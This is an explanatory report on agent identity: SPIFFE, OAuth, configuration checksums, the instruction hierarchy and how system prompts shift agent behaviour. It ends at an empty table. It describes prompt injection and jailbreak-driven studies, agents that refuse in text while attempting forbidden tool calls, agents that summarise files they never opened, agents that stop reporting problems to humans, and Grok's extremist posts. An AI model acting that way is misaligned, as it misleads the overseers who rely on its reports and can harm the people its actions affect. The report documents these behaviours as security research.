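# Should an AI agent's identity include its system prompt and other behavioural configuration?

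## What identity means in computer security, and what an AI agent is made of

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and carry them out through tools, such as searching a mailbox, editing a file or sending a payment. Companies now run agents inside systems that hold money and confidential records, and these systems accept or reject requests largely based on the requester's identity. An ordinary program's identity is based on its software, the machine it runs on or a secret key. But much of what an agent does depends on its system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator (whoever sets up and runs the agent) places before the user's input each time the program calls the model. An operator can rewrite the system prompt in a minute without changing the software, the machine or the key. Security engineers have not settled whether an agent's identity should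 include the prompt and the settings around it.

### Identifiers, attributes and permissions

A clerk in a company's accounts department logs in to the invoice system. Her employee number, 4417, is her identifier, the name or key by which a system distinguishes one principal from another. A principal is an entity to which a security system grants permissions and attributes actions, so if she deletes an invoice, the log will show that 4417 did it. To log in, she types a password and confirms the login on her phone. This is authentication, the step that establishes that the person at the keyboard is 4417. Authorization then determines what 4417 may do. Anyone in the accounts department may view invoices, so the system looks up her department. Her department is an attribute, a fact that the system records about a principal and that an access rule may test. An attribute can change while the identifier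 stays the same, so if she transfers to sales, she remains 4417 but can no longer view the invoices.

The company could have included the department in the number, making it ACC-4417. The clerk would then get a new identifier when she transferred, and the invoice system would treat her as a new person with no history. The choice between the two schemes is about how to keep records, and no fact about the clerk settles it. The same choice comes up with agents.

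Programs can be principals as well. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and entitlements, tied to the user or system that operates them. If a person lends an agent their login instead, the log no longer shows which of the two acted. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an industry survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as independent principals, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, which work for anyone who holds a copy. Agents that run on shared keys have no identity of their own, so the question of what an agent's identity should contain has not yet come up for those organisations.

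### How a program gets an identity today

For agents inside companies, NIST points to two existing mechanisms, OAuth 2.0 and SPIFFE. They rely on quite different evidence.

OAuth 2.0 is a standard that lets an application obtain limited access to a service, often on behalf of a user who has agreed to it. The application is called a client. *OAuth 2.0 Dynamic Client Registration Protocol* (Hunt, 2015) describes one way for a client to get its identifier. The client sends an authorization server facts about itself, and the server registers them and returns a client ID. This ID is public. Datacadamia's *Oauth*, a summary of the standard, compares it to a username and adds that it must never be used alone for authentication. The client therefore also has to present a secret or prove that it holds a key.

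A newer draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, removes the need to register in advance. In *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document*, the client ID is a web address from which the authorization server fetches a description of the client. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, adopted this scheme in its November 2025 specification, according to GitLab's *Implement Client ID Metadata Documents (CIMD) for MCP Authorization (SEP-991)*. GitLab's examples of what the description holds are a name, a logo, links to documentation and the addresses to which the server may send a user back after login. These details help a user or a server recognise an application, but they would be the same for any two agents that a company ships as one application, even if their instructions differ.

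SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a standard for workload identity, meaning an identity that a running program receives based on evidence from the machine about what software it is and where it runs. SPIRE is the implementation of SPIFFE most often mentioned in discussions of AI agents. A SPIRE installation has a central server, which signs identities, and a small background program on every machine. SPIRE's manuals call this program an "agent", but the general term "daemon" avoids confusion with AI agents.

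An administrator first writes a registration entry. According to SPIFFE's *Registering workloads*, an entry consists of a SPIFFE ID (the identifier), one or more selectors, and a parent ID that determines which machines the program may claim the identity on. A selector is a native property of a machine or program that SPIRE can verify before it issues an identity.

The checking then happens in two stages. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes them for a machine in Amazon's cloud. When the machine starts, its daemon hands the server an identity document from Amazon, and the server calls Amazon to confirm that the document is valid. Such evidence about what is running, signed by a party or device that the checker trusts, is called attestation. The server then gives the daemon its own identity and the list of registration entries for programs that may run on that machine. Later, a program on the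 machine requests its identity through a local connection. The program supplies none of the facts to be checked. The daemon gets the program's process number from the operating system and uses it to look up further properties, either from the operating system or from Kubernetes, which many companies use to place and run their containers. (A container is a running copy of a container image, which packages a program with what it needs to run.) If the properties match the selectors in an entry, the daemon returns an SVID, a signed certificate or token that carries the SPIFFE ID.

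How much the match proves depends on the entry. The one in SPIFFE's *Quickstart for Kubernetes* has two selectors for the program: a Kubernetes namespace (a named compartment of the cluster) and a service account (the account Kubernetes runs the program under). Any program in that namespace under that account gets the identity, whatever it does. A stricter entry can also require a particular container image by its digest, a hash that changes if any byte of the image changes.

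According to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference*, the daemon by default replaces each certificate once half its lifetime has passed, with one that carries the same SPIFFE ID. A program's credentials are therefore separate from its identifier, just as the clerk can change her password every month and remain 4417.

### What the checks read

SPIRE's built-in checks on programs read Unix user and group numbers, Docker labels and image IDs, Kubernetes namespaces and service accounts, properties of services managed by systemd on Linux, and job data from the cluster scheduler Slurm. The *Kubernetes Workload Attestor* from SPIRL, a commercial supplier, has a longer list. It can report the machine's name, the namespace, the service account, the names and IDs of container images, and any labels on the pod (the unit in which Kubernetes runs containers). It can also verify who signed the image,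 so a rule can require an image from the company's own release pipeline. If that verification fails, the program still passes attestation, but the signature facts are missing, so SPIRL warns that rules must require them to be present. The standard fields do not include a system prompt, a tool list or a model name.

An operator can depart from that normal case. If the engineers pack the prompt into the container image, editing the prompt changes the image digest, and an entry that requires the old digest will no longer match. Teams that want to edit prompts without rebuilding the image keep them outside it, in a file or a database, and then the digest covers only the code. An operator could also write a hash of the prompt into a Kubernetes annotation, a free-text note on the pod, which SPIRL will report if the operator has allowlisted that kind of annotation. SPIRL's *Docker Workload Attestor*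 can similarly expose environment variables, though by default it exposes none. But an annotation holds whatever the person who deployed the pod wrote there, and the check does not compare it with the text that the program later sends to the model.

The model can fall outside the check too. In the example architecture NIST uses for its work on agents, the agent and the reasoning model are separate components that exchange data many times during one task. When a company rents its model from a provider, the model runs on the provider's machines, and SPIRE on the company's machines attests only the code that calls the model.

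### The parts of an agent

An agent consists of several parts, which are controlled by different people and change at different rates. The frequencies below are rough and vary widely between companies.

| Part | What it does | Who can change it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers, learned in training, that turn input text into output text | The model's developer | With each new model version, typically weeks or months apart |
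| Code around the model | Assembles the input, calls the model and executes the tool calls that come back | The operator's engineers, or the supplier of the software | With each software release |
| System prompt | Sets the agent's role, rules and limits | Anyone who can write to the place where the operator keeps it | At any time; several times a day while a team is tuning it |
| Tools | Let the agent read from and act on other systems | The operator, who grants them, and the tool's owner, who can alter what a tool does or how its description reads | When the operator adds or removes one, or the owner updates it |
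| Memory | Carries notes and facts from one session to the next | The agent itself, its users, and anyone whose text it stores | As often as every task |
| Credentials | Let the agent into other systems | The identity system or an administrator | From hourly rotation to keys that nobody has changed in years |

Existing software security methods are fairly well suited to identifying weights and code, which are large files that change at known times, usually after someone has tested them. The prompt and the tool list are small, easy to edit, and often controlled by people who have no part in software releases. The descriptions in the tool list go into the model's input and so influence what the model tries to do, and the code around the model uses the same list to determine which calls to execute.

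Behavioural configuration means the settings that shape what an agent does without changing its code or model weights. It includes the system prompt, the tool definitions, the choice of model, the sampling settings (which control how random the choice of each word is) and standing instruction files. Otsuka and colleagues give the example of SOUL.md, where the agent software OpenClaw keeps an agent's persistent values and goals. The choice of model counts as configuration, even though the weights do not, because an operator can usually switch models by editing a line.

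Memory is hard to classify. It is outside the definition, but the code feeds it into the model's input, where it can steer the agent much as a prompt does. The distinction is even less clear when an agent is allowed to rewrite its own standing instructions, because its memory and its configuration are then partly the same file.

### Four kinds of identity, and one complaint about all of them

Because an AI agent has so many parts, "the agent's identity" can refer to several things. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four kinds of non-human identity and argue that people who confuse them choose the wrong solutions.

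Model identity belongs to the trained artefact: its weights, its architecture and the record of its training. A hash of the weights can represent this identity, which lasts until somebody retrains the model. Two deployments of the same weights have the same model identity even if they behave differently. Agent identity belongs to the configured deployment, including its system prompt, persona and tool grants. Workload identity belongs to one running process, and its usual credential is an SVID. A thousand copies of the same configured agent may run at once, each a separate workload. Delegated identity comes from what a person or organisation has authorised the program to do for them, and typically takes the form of an OAuth token that names both the user and the program acting for them. The paper concedes that this last kind is not really parallel to the rest, since a model, an agent or a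 workload can each carry a delegated grant.

The account of agent identity matters most here, but two details in it deserve some caution. It gives the lifetime of an agent identity as a session or a task, which fits an assistant configured for an afternoon's work but fits poorly for a payment agent that has run under one prompt for months. It also lists a hash of the system prompt among the typical artefacts of agent identity, although none of the authentication methods surveyed in the same paper checks one. The nearest thing in use is the Agent Card from Google's A2A protocol for communication between agents, a file in which an operator advertises an agent's name, address and skills. The operator can sign the card, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that no third party vouches for its contents.

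They complain more broadly that every current mechanism authenticates the container of identity and not the content of the agent. They use "container" more broadly than Kubernetes does, to include tokens, certificates, SVIDs and signed Agent Cards. By content they mean the model weights, the system prompt and the intent behind the agent's next tool call. An agent can present a valid SVID and act outside its mandate a moment later, for instance after a prompt injection, in which the model follows text in its input, such as a web page or email, as if it were an instruction from its operator or user.

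The fields that SPIRE and SPIRL read support the complaint about prompts, but the complaint goes too far about code, because an entry that requires a particular image digest does check what is inside the image. The complaint also groups intent with weights and prompts, which are different in kind. Weights and prompts are stored data, so anyone with access can hash them and compare the result with a record. Otsuka and colleagues themselves describe a proposed framework that does this for models by hashing the model's parameters and software version into the agent's identity document, so that a modified model invalidates the identity. Intent is not stored in any form that can be hashed. The lack of a mechanism for verifying intent is therefore a poor reason to leave prompts unverified, and a verified prompt would still not establish what the agent is about to do.

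### NIST's open questions

Standards bodies are still asking what an agent's identity should include. In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a draft concept paper for a possible demonstration project, with comments open until 2 April. In that paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask what metadata is essential for an agent's identity, and whether it should be fixed or ephemeral, for example dependent on the task. They also ask whether agent identities should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries, and how to enforce that.

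The system prompt does not appear by name in these questions. It is an obvious candidate for "essential metadata", but it is hard to classify as fixed or ephemeral, since a prompt may stay the same for months and then change twice in a day. Booth and colleagues come closer to the issue under authorization, where they ask whether access policies can update when an agent's context changes, such as when it gains new tools. The standards they are considering include OAuth, SPIFFE and Next Generation Access Control, which grants or refuses access based on attributes.

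The project's first phase covers agents inside enterprises and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, which makes the identification questions easier than they will be later. Inside one company, the team that runs an agent and the team that runs the payment system report to the same management, and one can look up the other's records. An external agent can be identified only by what it can prove. The paper doesn't answer any of the questions it raises. In the later *Back to the Future* post, which draws on the public comments, NIST promises another post on identity and authorization principles for designing agents.

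### Two agents and three designs

Suppose a company runs two agents from the same container image and with the same model, and only their prompts and tool lists differ. The invoice agent summarises supplier invoices. Its prompt describes how to write a summary, and it has a tool for reading documents. The payment agent releases payments of up to $5,000. Its prompt describes when to pay a supplier, and it has a tool for sending money.

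In Otsuka and colleagues' terms, the two have the same model identity but different agent identities. Their workload identities depend on how the company has registered them. If both run in the same namespace under the same service account, and the registration entry specifies only those two attributes, SPIRE gives both the same SPIFFE ID, and the payment system cannot use it to tell them apart. The payment system is the relying party, the service that receives a request and must decide whether to trust the requester. A careful company would fix this by giving each agent its own service account. The payment system then receives two different SPIFFE IDs and accepts payments from only one of them. That ID shows that a request comes from a program running under the payment agent's service account, but it stays the same if someone rewrites the program's prompt.

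There are three designs for dealing with this.

In a software-only identity design, configuration affects neither the agent's identity nor access decisions. The payment system checks the SPIFFE ID and applies its rules to the request. Whoever runs the agent manages the prompt, and the company controls it, if at all, by other means, such as reviewing edits before they go live.

Under configuration as identifier, changing an agent's configuration creates a new principal. The company might compute a configuration fingerprint, a cryptographic hash of the agent's behavioural configuration, and make it part of the agent's name. The invoice agent and the payment agent then have different names because their prompts and tools differ, even if they share a service account. If someone edits the payment agent's prompt, the agent gets a new name, which has no permissions in the payment system.

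If configuration is treated as an attribute, the agent keeps a stable identifier, and access rules can test its verified current configuration. The log and the registry treat the payment agent as the same principal before and after an edit to its configuration. The payment system accepts a request only if it comes from the payment agent and the company has approved the agent's current configuration for payments.

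Operators can already choose whether to put facts about a container in an identifier or record them separately. SPIRL lets them include a program's service account in the path of its SPIFFE ID, so that a different account produces a different ID, or carry the account as a separate claim in the token.

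## How the system prompt changes what the same model does

The invoice agent and the payment agent run on the same weights and the same code, so any difference in their behaviour has to come from the text and tools that the code gives the model. A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The software that runs the model draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats this, without changing the weights, until the output is complete. The output may be an answer to a user or a tool call, such as a request to pay a supplier.

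Let s be the system prompt, h the history (the user's request, the agent's earlier actions and tool results) and a the next action. p(a | s, h) is the probability that the model produces a when its input contains s and h. The weights determine the function p, and the operator chooses s.

Suppose a new supplier sends the payment agent an invoice for $4,800. If the prompt contains an instruction to pay every invoice under $5,000, the model might call the payment tool with probability 0.95. If the operator adds that the finance manager must approve the first payment to any supplier, the probability of paying at once might fall to 0.03, and the model would usually ask for approval instead. These probabilities are illustrative. The weights and the history are the same in both cases.

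The code sends the prompt with every call, so an edit takes effect at the next call that includes the new text, even halfway through a task. The software draws tokens at random, so the same s and h can lead to different actions.

### How the model tells the operator's text from the rest

The model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a supplier's email as one long sequence of tokens. Chat formatting marks where each begins. OpenAI's guide to Harmony, the format for its open-weight gpt-oss models, describes a program called a renderer that turns a list of messages, each labelled with a role, into tokens. Special markers open each message and give its role, such as "system". OpenAI warns that gpt-oss will not work correctly without this format.

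The names of the roles can be misleading. XTuner's *Chat Template Description*, a manual for a model-training toolkit, says that Harmony's system message contains details such as the reasoning effort, the model's knowledge cutoff date and the built-in tools, and that there is a separate developer role. In OpenAI's scheme the system message belongs to the model provider, so a company that builds an agent on an OpenAI model would normally put its standing instructions in the developer message. This report still calls those instructions the system prompt.

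The markers only label the text. The model can still act on an instruction in an email, and it has to learn from training that the operator's text takes precedence. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the intended ranking, called the instruction hierarchy, as system, developer, user, then tool. B₀ is the set of all possible responses, Cᵢ is the set that role i allows, and Bᵢ is the set that remains after going down the ranking to role i. If Cᵢ and Bᵢ₋₁ have any responses in common, then Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ. If they have none, the model should ignore role i's instruction, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

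For example, the operator forbids the invoice agent to reveal bank account numbers, and a user asks for a summary in three sentences. The agent can follow both instructions, so it should write three sentences without account numbers. The supplier's document contains a request to print the account number. Doing so would break the operator's rule, so the agent should disregard the request.

To apply this rule, a model has to work out from context whether tool text conflicts with the system prompt. It cannot simply treat system text as instructions and tool text as data. In an example from *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), a system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the organisation, and the agent retrieves an email through a tool. The same email can be plain information in one context and amount to a directive to share those details in another.

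Guo and colleagues at OpenAI train models to do this by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights so that responses with higher scores become more likely. They write a high-priority instruction and a short program that checks whether a response obeys it. A second model, the attacker, writes a lower-priority message intended to make the first model disobey, then tests and revises it within a limited number of attempts. The model in training answers the final version several times, and the program scores the answers. Some tasks only look forbidden, and refusing them counts as failure, because a model could otherwise score well by refusing everything. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes a simpler way to create conflicts, in which Claude Sonnet 4 rewrites half of the user prompts to contradict the system prompt.

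Training on the new data raised the rate at which GPT-5-Mini followed the higher-ranked instruction from 84.1% to 94.1%, averaged over 16 benchmarks. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, the rate rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. On conflicts between system and developer messages, it stayed at 86%. These are OpenAI's measurements of its own model, but they show that a model doesn't always obey its system prompt, and that how often it does depends on how the developer trained it.

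The operator also ranks below the company that trained the model. In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) says its models should obey users and developers except in certain categories of request. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that neither users nor developers can override its hard rules. An operator's prompt therefore selects among behaviours that the company has permitted, at least when the training works as intended.

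### How small differences add up over a task

An agent makes many choices in one task, and the prompt affects each of them. Suppose two prompts have a 5% chance of leading to different choices at each step, independent of the other steps. Over 20 steps, the chance of at least one different choice is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Over 50 steps, it is about 92%. If the chance at each step is 1%, the chance of at least one different choice over 20 steps is about 18%.

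The assumption of independence is often false, because two prompts usually lead to different behaviour only in particular situations. The rule about first payments matters only when the payment agent pays a new supplier, so a task without new suppliers may show no difference and a task with five may show several. When differences cluster like this, a given task is less likely to contain at least one than the formula suggests, even if the average rate is the same.

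The formula also stops at the first difference, but in practice that difference affects later steps. If one agent pays the supplier and the other writes to the finance manager, their histories now differ, so the model receives different values of h as well as s. The agents may then continue to diverge even on steps where the prompts alone would have made no difference. Many differences are harmless, though; for example, two agents that read the same two files in a different order may still write the same summary.

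### Experiments in which only the prompt changed

An experimenter has to hold everything else fixed to attribute a change in behaviour to the prompt, and this rarely happens in real use. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examines a career-reflection agent whose designers rewrote its prompt between two studies because participants found the agent repetitive. The second study used the same model but different participants, so the differences in the agent's behaviour could have come from either the new prompt or the new participants.

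Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, held the other factors fixed and measured what agents did as well as what they wrote. They gave six models simulated tools in six fields, including finance, law and pharmaceuticals, and asked them to take actions they should not take, such as retrieving patient records. Most of the requests used a jailbreak, a trick for bypassing a model's safety training. Each model ran with three versions of the same base prompt: one with nothing added, one with a few sentences telling it to check that each action was authorized, and one with a few sentences telling it to call tools early and often. The table shows how often a model made no forbidden tool call, out of roughly 750 runs per cell.

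| Model | Base prompt | Safety wording added | Tool-use wording added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73% of runs with one prompt and 16% with another that differed only in a few sentences at the end. Of the 18 comparisons between pairs of prompts, 16 remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple testing.

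Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that a model could score well on their measure by using no tools at all, because in most of the fields any call to a tool that could read sensitive data counted as forbidden. Under the base prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no tool calls in 74% of its runs, and in runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. The experiment is therefore better evidence that prompts change how much agents do than that prompts improve their judgement. Cartagena and Teixeira also scored the calls with their own enforcement library, Edictum, although their tests of the scoring rules and the low rate of false alarms on legitimate requests (3.8%) give some reassurance about the results.

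The agent's answers alone would have been a poor guide to its actions. Under the tool-use wording, GPT-5.2 refused the request in its final text in 266 runs, but it had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) studied only answers, but on a much larger scale. It tested 13 models on the same requests under eight families of system prompt, each with a different priority, and collected about 2.42 million valid responses. Prompts that asked the model to clarify unclear requests raised the share of clarifying responses to 47.4%, from 32.3% under the other families. Prompts that emphasised refusal raised refusals from 15.5% to 20.8%. The instructions shifted the distribution of responses but did not dictate them, since more than half of the responses under the clarification prompts were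 not clarifying ones.

They also asked whether prompts make models better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, or only more willing to refuse. Let H be the share of unsafe requests a model refuses and FA the share of safe requests it refuses by mistake. Discriminability is d′ = z(H) − z(FA), and the criterion is c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)], where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the model's refusals separate the two kinds of request better, and a lower c means it refuses more of both.

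The average criterion fell from 0.553 under prompts that emphasised answering to 0.302 under those that emphasised refusing, and it fell for all 13 models. Average discriminability (d′) varied much less, between 2.25 and 2.46 for the families that differed most. With d′ held at 2.4, the shift in criterion corresponds to refusing about 82% of unsafe requests instead of 74%, and about 7% of safe ones instead of 4%. An operator who adds stern safety wording to a prompt should expect the model to refuse more safe and unsafe requests, but has no particular reason to expect it to get better at telling them apart.

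The newest models contributed little to these figures. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each received only 28 to 30 requests in the refusal analysis. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified the responses. A human checked 105 of them and agreed with the final label on 72.

A short system prompt can also affect whether an agent does any work. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models folders of simulated public-service records, such as a hospital's staffing tables, and ran them 2,400 times under four one-line system prompts. Three prompts, such as "Do what you want.", left the agent free to choose what to do. The fourth was an instruction to write a text file summarising the files in the directory. Under the open prompts, 18.7% of runs produced a file or a task that the agent had set itself, and 96.9% read the records. Under the explicit task, 86.0%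 produced something but only 50.0% read the records, so in many runs the agent summarised files it had not opened.

### Grok in May and July 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok replies publicly to users on the social network X. Twice in 2025, it behaved so strangely that xAI published an explanation, and both times the company blamed Grok's instructions.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt directed it to give a specific response on a political topic, according to an xAI statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. When someone asked it to confirm a baseball player's salary, it discussed attacks on white farmers, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.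 The behaviour stopped within a few hours. BetaNews' *Elon Musk's xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated* reports that an employee made the change without the normal code review, and that xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts from then on. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that in February an xAI co-founder had blamed another employee's unapproved prompt change for a brief period in which Grok suppressed sources critical of Musk and Donald Trump.

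The July incident was worse, and its cause is harder to establish. On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In a thread quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI traced this to an update to an "upstream code path" at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update unexpectedly brought back deprecated instructions about how Grok should interpret users' posts, and it was live for 16 hours. According to the apology in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the old code made Grok susceptible to the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones. xAI added that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

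Other facts complicate that account. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions over the weekend of 4 July, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI removed that line on the Tuesday of the incident, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). On 12 July, the date of the apology, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*).

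Musk's remark and xAI's statement can both be true. If nobody changed the weights on 7 July, the weights cannot be the reason the behaviour began that night. But p(a | s, h) depends on the weights as well as on s, so a model with different training might have handled the old instructions without praising Hitler. Only xAI could test this, by running the old and new instructions on the same posts, and outsiders must rely on the explanation of the company responsible.

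The incidents also had different causes. In May somebody edited the prompt, while in July, according to xAI, a software update altered the instructions that reached the model. A company that tracked its agent's configuration only by comparing stored prompt files might miss a change like the one in July.

### Disobedience, different models and repeated runs

Knowing an agent's prompt is not enough to know how it will behave. When explicitly told to check authorization and leave personal data alone, GPT-5.2 still attempted a forbidden call in 27% of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes how a model can disobey its system prompt because it internally gives too much weight to a lower-ranked request, despite training meant to prevent this. Prompt injection exploits the same weakness.

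The effect of a prompt also depends on the model. The wording that encouraged tool use led five of Cartagena and Teixeira's six models to make more forbidden calls. DeepSeek V3.2 made fewer because it used tools less overall, with its average falling from 3.4 calls per run to 1.8. Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain this drop. In Kozachek and Srivastava's folders, the share of runs that produced something under open prompts ranged from zero for Gemma 3 12B to 90% for Apertus 8B, a wider gap than the one between the open prompts and the explicit task. Differences between models can also persist when the prompt changes. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests how well assistants support their users' control over their own decisions, compared nine models under four system-prompt conditions. The scores changed, but the gap between the leading models and the rest did not. Switching models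 while keeping the same prompt may therefore change an agent more than rewriting the prompt.

Then there is variation between runs with the same prompt and the same model. Kozachek and Srivastava repeated one of their conditions, with 15 runs per model each time. Llama 3.1 8B produced something in 53% of the original runs and in 100% of the repeats. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning had earlier moved the same model from 53% to between 80% and 100%, which looks like a strong effect of wording until one sees that the original wording later reached 100% as well. On the other hand, nine of the ten models kept their most frequent type of outcome in the repeat, so the general pattern was more stable than the rates. (For two of the models, the repeat used a newer version or a different host.)

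A company that tests an edited prompt will have trouble detecting small changes in behaviour. With about 252 runs per group, Cartagena and Teixeira could reliably detect only differences of at least 10 to 13 percentage points. If the company tries the payment agent 20 times before an edit and 20 times after and sees no difference, it has ruled out little more than a drastic change.

### Why the size of an edit is a poor guide

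Research on prompt sensitivity has long suggested that small edits to a prompt can have large effects, so a company may need to review minor edits as well as major rewrites. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that formatting alone could shift a model's performance by up to 76 percentage points on some tasks. It also reports a shift of 30 points from changing the character that separates the examples in a prompt. These figures measure accuracy on test questions, mostly with models that developers have since replaced, so they are better evidence about past models than current ones. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 open models and found that larger models and models with supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) are less sensitive.

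Even when models are less sensitive to their prompts, the effect of a change can be hard to predict. Kozachek and Srivastava placed Qwen 2.5 7B in a folder of education records and gave it several versions of an open prompt. When told "Do what you want", the model said in 60% of runs that it needed an instruction. One rewording with the same meaning lowered this to zero and another raised it to 100%, with ten runs for each. A seemingly larger change had almost no effect on most models. When the prompt pointed the agent to the files and asked it to see what needed doing, nine models produced something in 19% of runs, compared with 17% under the open prompts.

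*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect this. It treats the model as a function of its prompt and uses a Taylor expansion, a standard way of approximating how a function changes near a given point. To a first approximation, the change in output is the change in input multiplied by the function's slope in that direction. A short edit in a steep direction can therefore change the output more than a long edit in a nearly flat one. Counting the altered words measures neither the slope nor how far the input has moved inside the model.

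Whether a change in behaviour matters also depends on which behaviour one looks at. Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, gave coding agents a repair task that they could not complete without editing a test file they had been told to leave alone. Under a strict prompt that declared the file out of scope, Claude Fable 5.1 reported the problem to a human in all 6 runs. Under a shorter prompt that forbade changes to the tests and told the agent to stop if it found them flawed, it did so in none of 7. It never edited the file under either prompt. The numbers are small, and Zhang treats the strict-prompt runs as descriptive only. On these results, a company that cares only about the protected file would see no difference between the prompts, but one that relies on its agents to report problems would lose those reports under the shorter prompt.

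Adding one zero to the limit in the payment agent's prompt raises it from $5,000 to $50,000. If an engineer instead rewrote the whole prompt in plainer English but kept every rule, the agent might pay exactly the same invoices as before, even though a text comparison would show the rewrite as by far the larger change.

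## Turning a configuration into an identifier

Since even a one-character edit to a prompt can matter, an identifier based on configuration has to change with every edit. Cryptographic hashes have this property. SHA-256, one of the most widely used, turns an input of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters (0–9 and a–f). The same input always gives the same output, and nobody has found two different inputs that give the same output.

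The paper *Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) and a technical draft for the IETF, *Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, 2026), propose a way to build such a hash into OAuth. (A JWT, or JSON Web Token, is a signed text that carries facts, called claims, from one system to another.) The proposal is mainly for programs that contain several agents. If the agents share one OAuth client ID, a service cannot tell which of them sent a request, and an agent with few permissions may be able to use a token intended for another.

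### What goes into the checksum

Goswami calls the fingerprint an agent checksum. It is a SHA-256 hash of the agent's ID, its prompt, its tools and, optionally, its settings.

| Part | What the checksum covers | Changes that leave it the same |
|---|---|---|
| Agent ID | The name under which the operator registers the agent | None |
| System prompt | The text, without blank lines or the spaces at either end of a line | New indentation |
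| Tools (default) | Each tool's name, description and parameters | New code behind the tool |
| Tools (stricter option) | The same, plus the source code of the tool's function | New comments or layout, and new code in other functions that the tool calls |
| Settings (optional) | Model name, sampling settings and maximum output length | New weights behind the same model name |

Under the default for tools, the checksum can miss major changes in what a tool does. If an engineer changed the code behind the payment agent's tool so that every payment went to a different account, the tool's name, description and parameters would stay the same, and so would the checksum. Goswami accepts this so that teams can improve a tool without registering the agent again. The stricter option would detect the change if it is in the tool's own function. A container image digest would also detect it, provided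 the code is in the image. Neither would detect a change to a tool that runs on another company's server.

### Putting the fields into a standard form

The same configuration can be stored in many ways. One program might list the tools before the prompt and another after it, and Windows and Unix mark the end of a line differently. Each variant would have its own hash, so both sides must convert the configuration to a standard form before they hash it. Goswami requires RFC 8785, a published set of rules for writing JSON, the text format in which many programs exchange data. RFC 8785 fixes the order of the fields, the spacing and the way numbers appear. In this form, a short configuration for the payment agent looks like this:

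```
{"agent_id":"payment-agent","configuration":{"model_name":"model-a","temperature":0},"prompt_template":"Pay supplier invoices of up to $5,000.","tools":[{"description":"Send money to a supplier","name":"send_payment","parameters":{}}]}
```

The check can't detect changes to anything the conversion removes. Goswami's sample code strips the prompt's indentation, which is usually but not always harmless. Suppose a prompt contains the line "If the supplier is on the approved list:" with "Pay without asking." indented below it. If someone removes the indentation, the model may read the second line as a rule for all suppliers, but the checksum stays the same.

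The draft's written rule and its sample code produce different checksums. The fields called "agent_id", "prompt_template" and "configuration" in the rule are called "id", "prompt" and "config" in the code. The code also uses a standard Python function that by default puts a space after every comma and colon and writes a temperature of zero as 0.0, whereas RFC 8785 forbids those spaces and requires 0. If one team followed the rule and another copied the code, they would compute different checksums for the same agent, and the server would refuse its requests. A later version could easily fix this, but the mismatch shows how exactly the two sides must agree. According to Goswami, mismatches most often occur because the two sides clean up the prompt differently.

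### One added sentence

If the company adds the sentence "Ask the finance manager before the first payment to any supplier" to the payment agent's prompt and changes nothing else, the old and new checksums will look unrelated. They should match in about 4 of their 64 places, the average for two random strings of 64 hexadecimal characters (64 ÷ 16). Adding just a full stop to a standard test sentence has the same effect.

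| Input | SHA-256 |
|---|---|
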